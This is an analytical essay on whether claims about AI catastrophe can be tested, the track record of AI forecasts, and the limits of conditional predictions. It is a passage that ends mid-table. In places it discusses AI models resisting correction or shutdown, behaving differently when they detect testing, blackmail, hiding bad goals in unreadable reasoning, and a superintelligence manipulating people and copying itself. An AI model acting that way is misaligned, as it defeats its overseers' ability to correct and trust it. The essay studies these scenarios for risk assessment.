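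Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts all of a network's connections directly. They think this is closer to how a brain learns, as when people who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it too. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum answers that developers also act on the network indirectly, through a training rule simple enough to fit in DNA, and that they choose the rule largely by seeing what works. Researchers can investigate this part of the dispute now by measuring how closely a model's behaviour in new situations follows from what its developers trained it on.

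### A test that comes only once

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour from AI today should not reassure anyone. They say an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but past some point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker systems, but the ideas have to work on the stronger ones at the first attempt.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They observe that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe problems and correct them. They say that genetically engineering people to be more intelligent would also pass through many intermediate stages.

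A gradual rise in AI capability would give engineers more chances to learn, but it wouldn't remove the first occasion on which an AI could win. So the speed of the rise matters less than whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. The same question arises on a smaller scale whenever developers release a more capable model. Suppose an optimist thinks a safety fix has a 90% chance of still working in the next generation, and a pessimist thinks the chance is 50%. If five independent fixes all still work, the evidence favours the optimist by about 19 to 1, while a single failure favours the pessimist by 5 to 1.

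A pessimist might instead expect every fix to work until an AI is strong enough to gain by disobeying. S.K. suggests something like this, noting that no existing model could survive independently or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. S.K. also thinks that leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them. On this version of the theory, five successes in a row would be no evidence either way. It may be true, but a pessimist who adopts it can't also cite failures in today's models as support.

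Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "would most naturally predict" it. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of unfalsifiability in their title, because a theory that predicts such plots is testable, and the shortage of plots is evidence against it. The shortage is only weak evidence if the theory predicts plots just from AIs that could succeed. The charge is fair against someone who switches to this narrower prediction to escape the evidence, but not against someone who held it from the beginning.

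### What would count against iteration

The opposing view is that developers will make AI safe the way manufacturers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. They also say the view would fail if AI went instantaneously from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity.

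That would be a fair test, but it could be fatal, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people would learn this only when iteration failed at the critical moment. The car comparison doesn't help much here, since engineers can still recall a model after a failure kills a car's passengers.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could destroy it. People would have to build the system, give up control over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to dangerous weapons, and fail to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the first offer little protection, because a superintelligence could manipulate people, break into weapons systems and copy itself to many places. This conclusion follows largely from how they define superintelligence, so an optimist who expects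 a less powerful system can reject it.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a dangerous AI, but this assumes that people would recognise the danger and cooperate to stop. They doubt the first assumption because new abilities in AI models are hard to predict and developers understand little about how their models work. Against the second, they cite a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months, which no leading company did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that would stop for a real danger might have ignored the letter if it saw no danger in the models of 2023.

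Both assumptions suggest observations that would count against iteration well before a catastrophe. One would be a serious fault that developers had tested for but discovered only after it caused harm. Another would be a company releasing a model it agreed was dangerous. S.K. adds a third by citing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company's researchers can no longer read a model's reasoning, so they miss its bad goals and use it to help build a worse model. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but it identifies something to check, which is whether researchers can still read their models' reasoning.

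*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposes a public test in which an AI company makes a claim about its ability to control its systems, worded so that failure would be impossible to deny. The claim would have to be testable, bear strongly on whether extreme measures are needed, matter to the public and decision-makers, and be acceptable to the company. The author leaves finding such a claim as an open problem and calls the idea extremely unrealistic for now.

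In a modest version, a company that had corrected a behaviour such as blackmail could predict that outside testers would find it in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, both in the current model and in the next two. The testers would use situations the company had never seen. If they found the behaviour more often than predicted, iteration would have failed to correct a specific problem by a known date. The result would help decide between the two theories only if pessimists gave their own predicted rate before the trials began.

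### Which complaints stick

Observations can bear on both sides' arguments about AI catastrophe, despite complaints that they can't. Each side already cites the behaviour of current models as evidence, and the dispute over Anthropic's correction could be resolved in favour of either.

The complaint that the decisive test will come too late applies both to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and to the optimists' reliance on iteration. Yudkowsky and Soares make the problem part of their theory, while optimists tend to overlook it.

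Both sides can also be accused of rescuing a claim after it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models a noisy source of evidence when the models are friendly, but count misbehaviour as support for their theory. If misbehaviour makes their theory more probable, good behaviour in the same tests must make it less probable, if only slightly. Optimists would make the same mistake if they counted both failures and periods without failures as evidence of progress on safety.

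Whether the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe makes distinctive predictions depends on which rival view it is compared with. Pessimists made risky predictions that people who thought general, agentic AI was far away or impossible would have rejected. They have made far fewer that distinguish their view from that of optimists who expected the same systems, and those optimists have made equally few. Either side could change that by stating how often it expects a correction made in one model to fail in the next.

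## How reliable long-range AI forecasts are

Pessimists and optimists about AI have made few predictions that would distinguish their views, but many people have published dated forecasts of AI progress. Researchers have checked some of the forecasts whose dates have passed, looking back one to five years. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050 or 2100, so a planner has to decide how much a good short-range record counts in favour of a long-range estimate.

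### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants worked on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions could be settled within three years, others only in 2100. Eighty participants were experts in these subjects, and the other 89 were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events over shorter periods. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded other participants.

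In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of argument, which changed few minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph. A planner who asked one person from each group could get answers that differed by a factor of 100.

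By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and that September the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
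|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the four likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But a single general speed-up in AI would have produced all four results, so the true figure is probably nearer to the largest single ratio, just under 4.

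Planners can't always rely on the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives two examples from climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

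Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions gave the formulas some advantage, because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

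The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views of long-run risk and found that every correlation was close to zero. A planner therefore can't use the scores to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates. The test was weak because 38 questions can only roughly separate good forecasters from lucky ones, and because someone could predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge whether people will keep control of AI. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI as capable as people across all kinds of tasks. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed this, and the experts gave 9%.

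More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

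Forecasters underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, but most correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now. A planner therefore can't correct for the error by making every AI forecast a few years earlier.

### Two scenarios and their records

A tournament question covers one outcome, while a scenario has to describe how multiple developments will fit together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* during a weekend workshop in 2021. Nardo (2026) sorted the scenario's claims by subject in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

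Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up well. He expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which was about right, and 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant. His predictions about politics and culture were less accurate. He predicted a surge of AI propaganda, which was smaller than he had feared, and an internet divided into separate ideological territories, which hasn't happened. He also thought AI would shift people's political views, but has since said he was probably wrong about that.

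Nardo's explanation for the difference is that AI capabilities have followed fairly steady trends that a forecaster can extend, while there is no comparable trend for how the public will react to an AI accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Sorting the predictions involves some judgement. For example, Nardo counts the prediction that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings as a mostly technical success, although it is partly about business. But Kokotajlo has conceded the main political misses himself. These misses matter more to governance researchers than to engineers, because governance plans depend on what governments and voters will do.

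*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo's next scenario, was much more detailed. It describes AI systems that take over programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the leading developers slow down and one in which they race. The team said it was aiming for predictive accuracy, and it included many numbers that readers could check.

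The year in the title of AI 2027 was the team's mode, the year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive, but many readers took it as a firm prediction. The team's medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and 45% to later years or never. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

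The team already drew this distinction when the scenario came out. Its co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 and that other members' medians ran into the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. But the team kept the title and didn't add a note to the scenario's introduction to prevent the misunderstanding until November 2025. That month, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated Kokotajlo's later dates as a sign that American policy rested on a myth.

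In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something due 21 months after publication would arrive after 32 months. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

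The forecasters graded themselves, and their scores depend on how they combined the measures. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the 65% to 75%. Todd, an outsider, checked one number. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Nardo found that one political prediction was clearly wrong. The scenario had the Chinese government centralising the country's AI labs and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

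Naam's deeper objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. The scenario's forecasts rely heavily on time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluator METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete at a given success rate. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons, and at an 80% success rate OpenAI's grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the gap may not hold across the leading companies. Still, even a forecaster who predicted every benchmark correctly could be wrong about when AI will do most of a company's research.

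The team's dates have moved a great deal. It now forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median had moved to November 2027. A planner who had chosen a policy to suit the first date would have had to choose again within eight months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

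The ranges around these medians are also wide. In August, Lifland's median for the same milestone was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, so a delay caused by governments slowing AI down would not count against the forecasts. This condition isn't an excuse, because the team stated it in advance, but it means the forecasts don't predict when the Automated Coder will actually arrive.

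In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) quotes the forecasting team as saying that if METR was right, the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, and all the team's forecasters now expected an AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had been among the boldest forecasters, had put the chance of benchmark trends accelerating as they did at only about 4%.

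### Whether anyone can justify a probability of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on probabilities of extinction, not to forecasts of milestones like these. One of their reasons is that they think a state owes its citizens a justification for burdensome restrictions. They also argue that a forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a theory or calibrated judgement, and that all three fail for AI extinction. When they reissued their essay in 2026, they added that they weren't accusing forecasters of intending to mislead, and that Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel on AI.

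Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

They concede that no event has a single correct reference class. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could be treated as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. A defender of extinction forecasts can go further and split the path to extinction into steps. Existing records of how often safeguards fail and how governments respond to warnings could rule out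 extreme probabilities for some steps.

However, most of the uncertainty in the result will come from the least understood step. Suppose past cases justify a 50% probability for each of two steps, and the chance of losing control after both could be anything from 0.1% to 50%. The overall probability could then be anything from 0.025% to 12.5%, a range about as wide as the disagreement in the tournament.

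A theory can sometimes substitute for past cases, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones occur from the way frequency falls as energy rises. Physicists have used data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this doesn't help with the question of control.

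Defenders can answer that a model of part of the problem is better than none, and that researchers are building such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions that bear on quantitative models of AI risk and compares two leading approaches. But it also draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out a research agenda of open questions, so the field is still a long way from the asteroid calculation. The lack of a theory doesn't favour low estimates either, since those also need a basis.

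A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still ask people to trust her judgement because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could show whether she overestimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule.

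The calculation works roughly like this:

1. Call the cautious forecaster's minimum ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, the average difference in score is of order ε, so over all events it is of order ε × ε = ε², or 0.0001.
3. Chance makes scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The uncertainty in an average over N forecasts is therefore about √(0.1/N).
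4. For that uncertainty to be much smaller than ε², N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million.

With the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the difference is of order ε³ and the number of forecasts rises to about a trillion.

But these enormous numbers come largely from the design of the test. The two forecasters answer different questions, and 99% of the questions aren't about rare events. Suppose researchers instead gave both forecasters the same 2,000 questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1% and averaging 0.5%. About ten of the events would happen. The cautious forecaster, who gave each event a 1% chance, would expect 20. If he were right, ten or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time, so this result would be good evidence against him. The error would be even easier to detect if a forecaster gave a 1% chance to one-in-a-million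 events. If he were right, there would be only about a 0.7% chance that none of 500 such events happened.

Researchers can detect overestimates of rare events if they have enough rare events to check, but they can't collect hundreds that resemble human extinction. A forecaster might be excellent at judging the risk of floods and bank failures and still be poor at judging the risk of extinction, so the argument about judgement depends again on the problem of reference classes. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities on the ground that they let people track who is accurate about AI progress. They do, and that is useful, but the tournament showed no link between such accuracy and any particular view of extinction.

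Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement gives AI risk high priority. The wording of a question also affects the estimates. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. The difference would probably have been smaller among people who had already thought hard about the question.

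Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why the estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They also wrote in 2024 that if any estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, not the AI experts'. Scores published in 2025 weakened that advice, since the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and did worse on AI. This doesn't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low, but it makes the experts' higher figure harder to dismiss as enthusiasm.

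Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. Another reader pointed out that a probability of doom leaves it unclear what people are assumed to do about the danger. The chance that an asteroid destroys civilisation might be tiny only because people would deflect it, so it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme because the risk is low.

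In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI and that expert guesses may be the best available. But Lohn points out that analysts can express uncertainty without giving a probability.

### AI forecasters and rare events

When Narayanan and Kapoor first published their essay, skilled people were clearly better forecasters than AI systems, but that is no longer true on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

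Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity between human and AI forecasters means the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. This doesn't show that the two are equal. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) directly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by a statistically negligible 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

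This skill may not extend to long-run risk. Developers improve a forecasting bot partly by giving it only the information available before a past event, checking its prediction, changing its instructions and running it again. They can do this thousands of times with elections and prices, but no such data exist for the risks of 2050. Accuracy also declines with distance, even on ordinary questions. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead. Exceptional skill therefore added about eight months of range, while a forecast for 2050 must reach 24 years ahead.

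Forecasters' overall record can also hide weaknesses in important areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, which found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI itself seems hard to forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its fluid-flow proof that September.

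Conditional questions are a further problem. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed top superforecasters. A bot that predicts more AI accidents if a government passes a safety law could be right even if the law causes none, because governments tend to pass such laws when accidents are already increasing. The institute is studying this problem with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

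In September 2026 the institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI models to forecast catastrophic risks. AIRO takes the median of separate forecasts from four leading models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). According to the institute's project page, each model does its own research online and gives a short rationale, and the process runs weekly. At launch, the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

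On a similar question, the institute's panel of human experts had estimated 2% by 2050, a third as much. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a much narrower spread than in the tournament. But two of the models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and they had presumably learned from much of the same text, including earlier forecasts. They probably share some errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters would be.

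AIRO's figures also look low beside some others, mainly because it counts only very severe outcomes as catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Those experts counted more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, so their figures don't contradict AIRO's.

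AIRO may be most useful for its forecasts of smaller disasters. The models also estimate the chance that AI-related incidents will cause harm above various thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that people can see smaller losses happen and might learn something from them about larger ones. If AIRO gave each of 50 unrelated losses a 10% chance and 15 of them occurred, researchers would know within a few years that it had been underestimating that kind of harm.

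If small and large AI disasters have the same causes, evidence that small ones are more likely is also evidence that extinction is more likely. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because the same physics governs both. But small AI losses might come mostly from fraud and software faults, while the largest would require an AI that people could no longer control. In that case, a long run of accurate forecasts about fraud would be weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable. A record of predicting how often AI systems evade their developers' controls would be more informative.

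AIRO also estimates how the risks would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Assuming a capability score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast for March 2027, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Researchers will be able to check the capability forecasts in March 2027, but they won't be able to observe how often catastrophes would have occurred if AI had reached a different level of capability by then.

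## Conditional predictions and scenarios

AIRO's estimate that catastrophe would become more likely if AI advanced faster than expected is a conditional prediction. Governance researchers rely heavily on such claims, because they plan for circumstances that may never arise. In his work on history and politics, Popper argued that science normally produces conditional predictions, but that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history.

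### Popper's case against prophecy

Popper contrasted the conditional prediction "if X takes place, then Y will take place" with the unconditional prophecy "Y will take place". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises how he thought scientists get from one to the other:

conditional prediction + statement that its conditions hold = unconditional prophecy.

Astronomers predict eclipses by combining a conditional prediction with observations. They use the laws of motion to work out where the moon will be if it starts at a given place and speed, and they observe its actual place and speed. They can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Popper thought few other systems are like this and that human society certainly isn't, so success in predicting eclipses is no reason to expect to predict revolutions.

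Popper criticised historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. He thought historicists mistake trends for laws. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, but a trend is a fact about one period and can stop when the circumstances behind it change. He accepted that knowing about a trend can be useful but denied that anyone could base a scientific prediction on one.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, quotes a forecast that illustrates the problem. In 2002, completely immobilised patients could use a brain–computer interface to spell words at 2 bits a minute. By 2006 they had reached 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Draft workshop minutes projected that, at "a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020.

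But two measurements don't determine a rate of progress. Speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 6,000 bits a minute on the same scale. If the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would reach that level in about 2013. If it kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year instead, they would get there in about 2630. Someone who knew why the speed was rising might be able to choose between these dates, but the trend alone gives no reason to prefer either. AI forecasters face a similar choice when they decide whether the doubling time of some measure of AI ability will stay constant or keep shrinking.

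Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because new knowledge changes that course and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. This argument would apply even if someone had explained the trends. Its second premise is close to a truism. For example, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, in 2017, and anyone who had predicted that design in full detail in 2016 would have invented it.

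Popper's argument rules out a detailed timetable for AI progress that depends on methods nobody has invented, but people can still estimate the chance that somebody will invent them. Todd, for example, could put a probability on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem without knowing how the proof would go. The argument also allows many conditional predictions. An engineer can calculate how much electricity a data centre will use if it runs a million chips of a known type, whatever anyone discovers about algorithms.

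Popper also concluded that governments couldn't plan the future of a whole society, because that future would depend partly on knowledge they didn't yet have. He preferred policies that citizens could evaluate and then change or drop.

His objection is serious for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the group behind AI 2027. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres couldn't prevent this. Other readers replied that the plan also slows research on algorithms, and that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends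 on large amounts of computing power. Nobody can be sure such an algorithm exists until someone finds it.

The plan allows for failure. If the agreement collapsed, each country could disable or destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it. The race would then restart from roughly where it had stopped, with no extra computing power to speed it up.

### Conditionals that nobody can test

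AI 2040 rests on the conditional prediction that if the two governments adopt the plan, people will probably get through the arrival of superintelligence without a catastrophe. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under the plan. He and his co-authors give only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it, so the prediction will probably never be tested directly.

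If the governments never sign the agreement, one analyst can maintain that it would have delayed superintelligence by ten years and another that it would have collapsed within one. Nothing that happens will contradict either of them. On the simplest logical reading of "if", both are right, because a conditional counts as true whenever its condition is false. Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true, and a planner can learn nothing from its truth.

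Sometimes the condition fails because people took the warning seriously. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of researchers who warned that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would lead to discrimination against minorities. The harm so far has been smaller than readers of those warnings might have feared. Lazar credits the researchers, who exposed the bias early and proposed ways to reduce it. A sceptic could answer that the researchers exaggerated the danger. Modest harm is consistent with both explanations, so it can't settle the dispute.

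Other conditions are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect the full automation of labour until 2116. The second milestone requires businesses to use the machines, but many readers would take the two descriptions to mean much the same. A prediction that begins "once AI can do everyone's job" could therefore be tested in 2047 or not until 2116. If it failed in 2047, its author could say that the condition hadn't been met yet.

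A conditional can also be empty because its condition contains the outcome. "If AI is properly aligned, it won't cause a catastrophe" can't fail if people call an AI properly aligned only when it causes no catastrophe. A pessimist makes the same mistake by predicting that disaster will follow if people lose control of a superintelligence, and then counting only disasters as loss of control. To avoid this, a forecaster has to describe the condition so that someone could check it before knowing the outcome, as in "If an AI obeys shutdown orders in 10,000 surprise tests".

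### Testing the mechanism and the links

When nobody can test a whole conditional, researchers can often test the mechanism behind it in an earlier or smaller case. For example, those who warned about biased hiring algorithms could give a model the records of past applicants and check whether it treated similar people differently, without waiting for a careless employer to harm anyone.

The plan in AI 2040 depends on each country being able to detect cheating by the other. The plan's defenders estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. A government could test the equipment now by having one team run unreported training jobs in a data centre while another team tried to find them. Because a hostile state would hide its work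 better than a volunteer team, failing to find the jobs would be strong evidence against the plan, while finding them would be weaker evidence for it.

Researchers can also split a long conditional into links and examine each separately. AI 2040 needs at least these:

1. The US government decides to seek a slowdown.
2. China agrees to one.
3. Inspectors can detect serious cheating.
4. The agreement lasts for about a decade.
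5. Researchers use that time to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

Engineers can investigate the third link, and historians of arms control can provide some evidence about the second and fourth. The fifth is the hardest to test early, although researchers can check whether today's AI models help with safety research. Kokotajlo thinks the least likely part of the plan is probably its demand for total research transparency, which would require developers to publish how they train their models.

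Writing out the steps in a scenario can also lead its writers to reorder them. Almost nothing important happens in AI 2040 until the United States and China reach an agreement. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted this, because he now thinks China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already regulated its own companies.

The list above leaves out a link about timing. In the scenario, the agreement takes effect in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have become superintelligent. But when Kokotajlo discussed the plan in July, he thought AI was as likely as not to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. By November, his whole team expected an AI capable of taking over that research to arrive in 2027. If they are right, an agreement in 2029 would come too late to have the effect it has in the scenario, even if every other link held.

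### When a likelier outcome is not an effect

Sarma and colleagues observe that officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change that chance. The review recommends asking conditional questions instead, such as how AI capabilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic policies. This is an improvement, but a conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead an official about what her policy would cause.

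In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 40 require companies to get a licence before they deploy powerful AI. The table shows how many of the countries had a serious AI accident in one year.

| Countries | Number | With an accident | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI use, licensing law | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Heavy AI use, no law | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Light AI use, licensing law | 10 | 1 | 10% |
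| Light AI use, no law | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All with the law | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| All without it | 60 | 15 | 25% |

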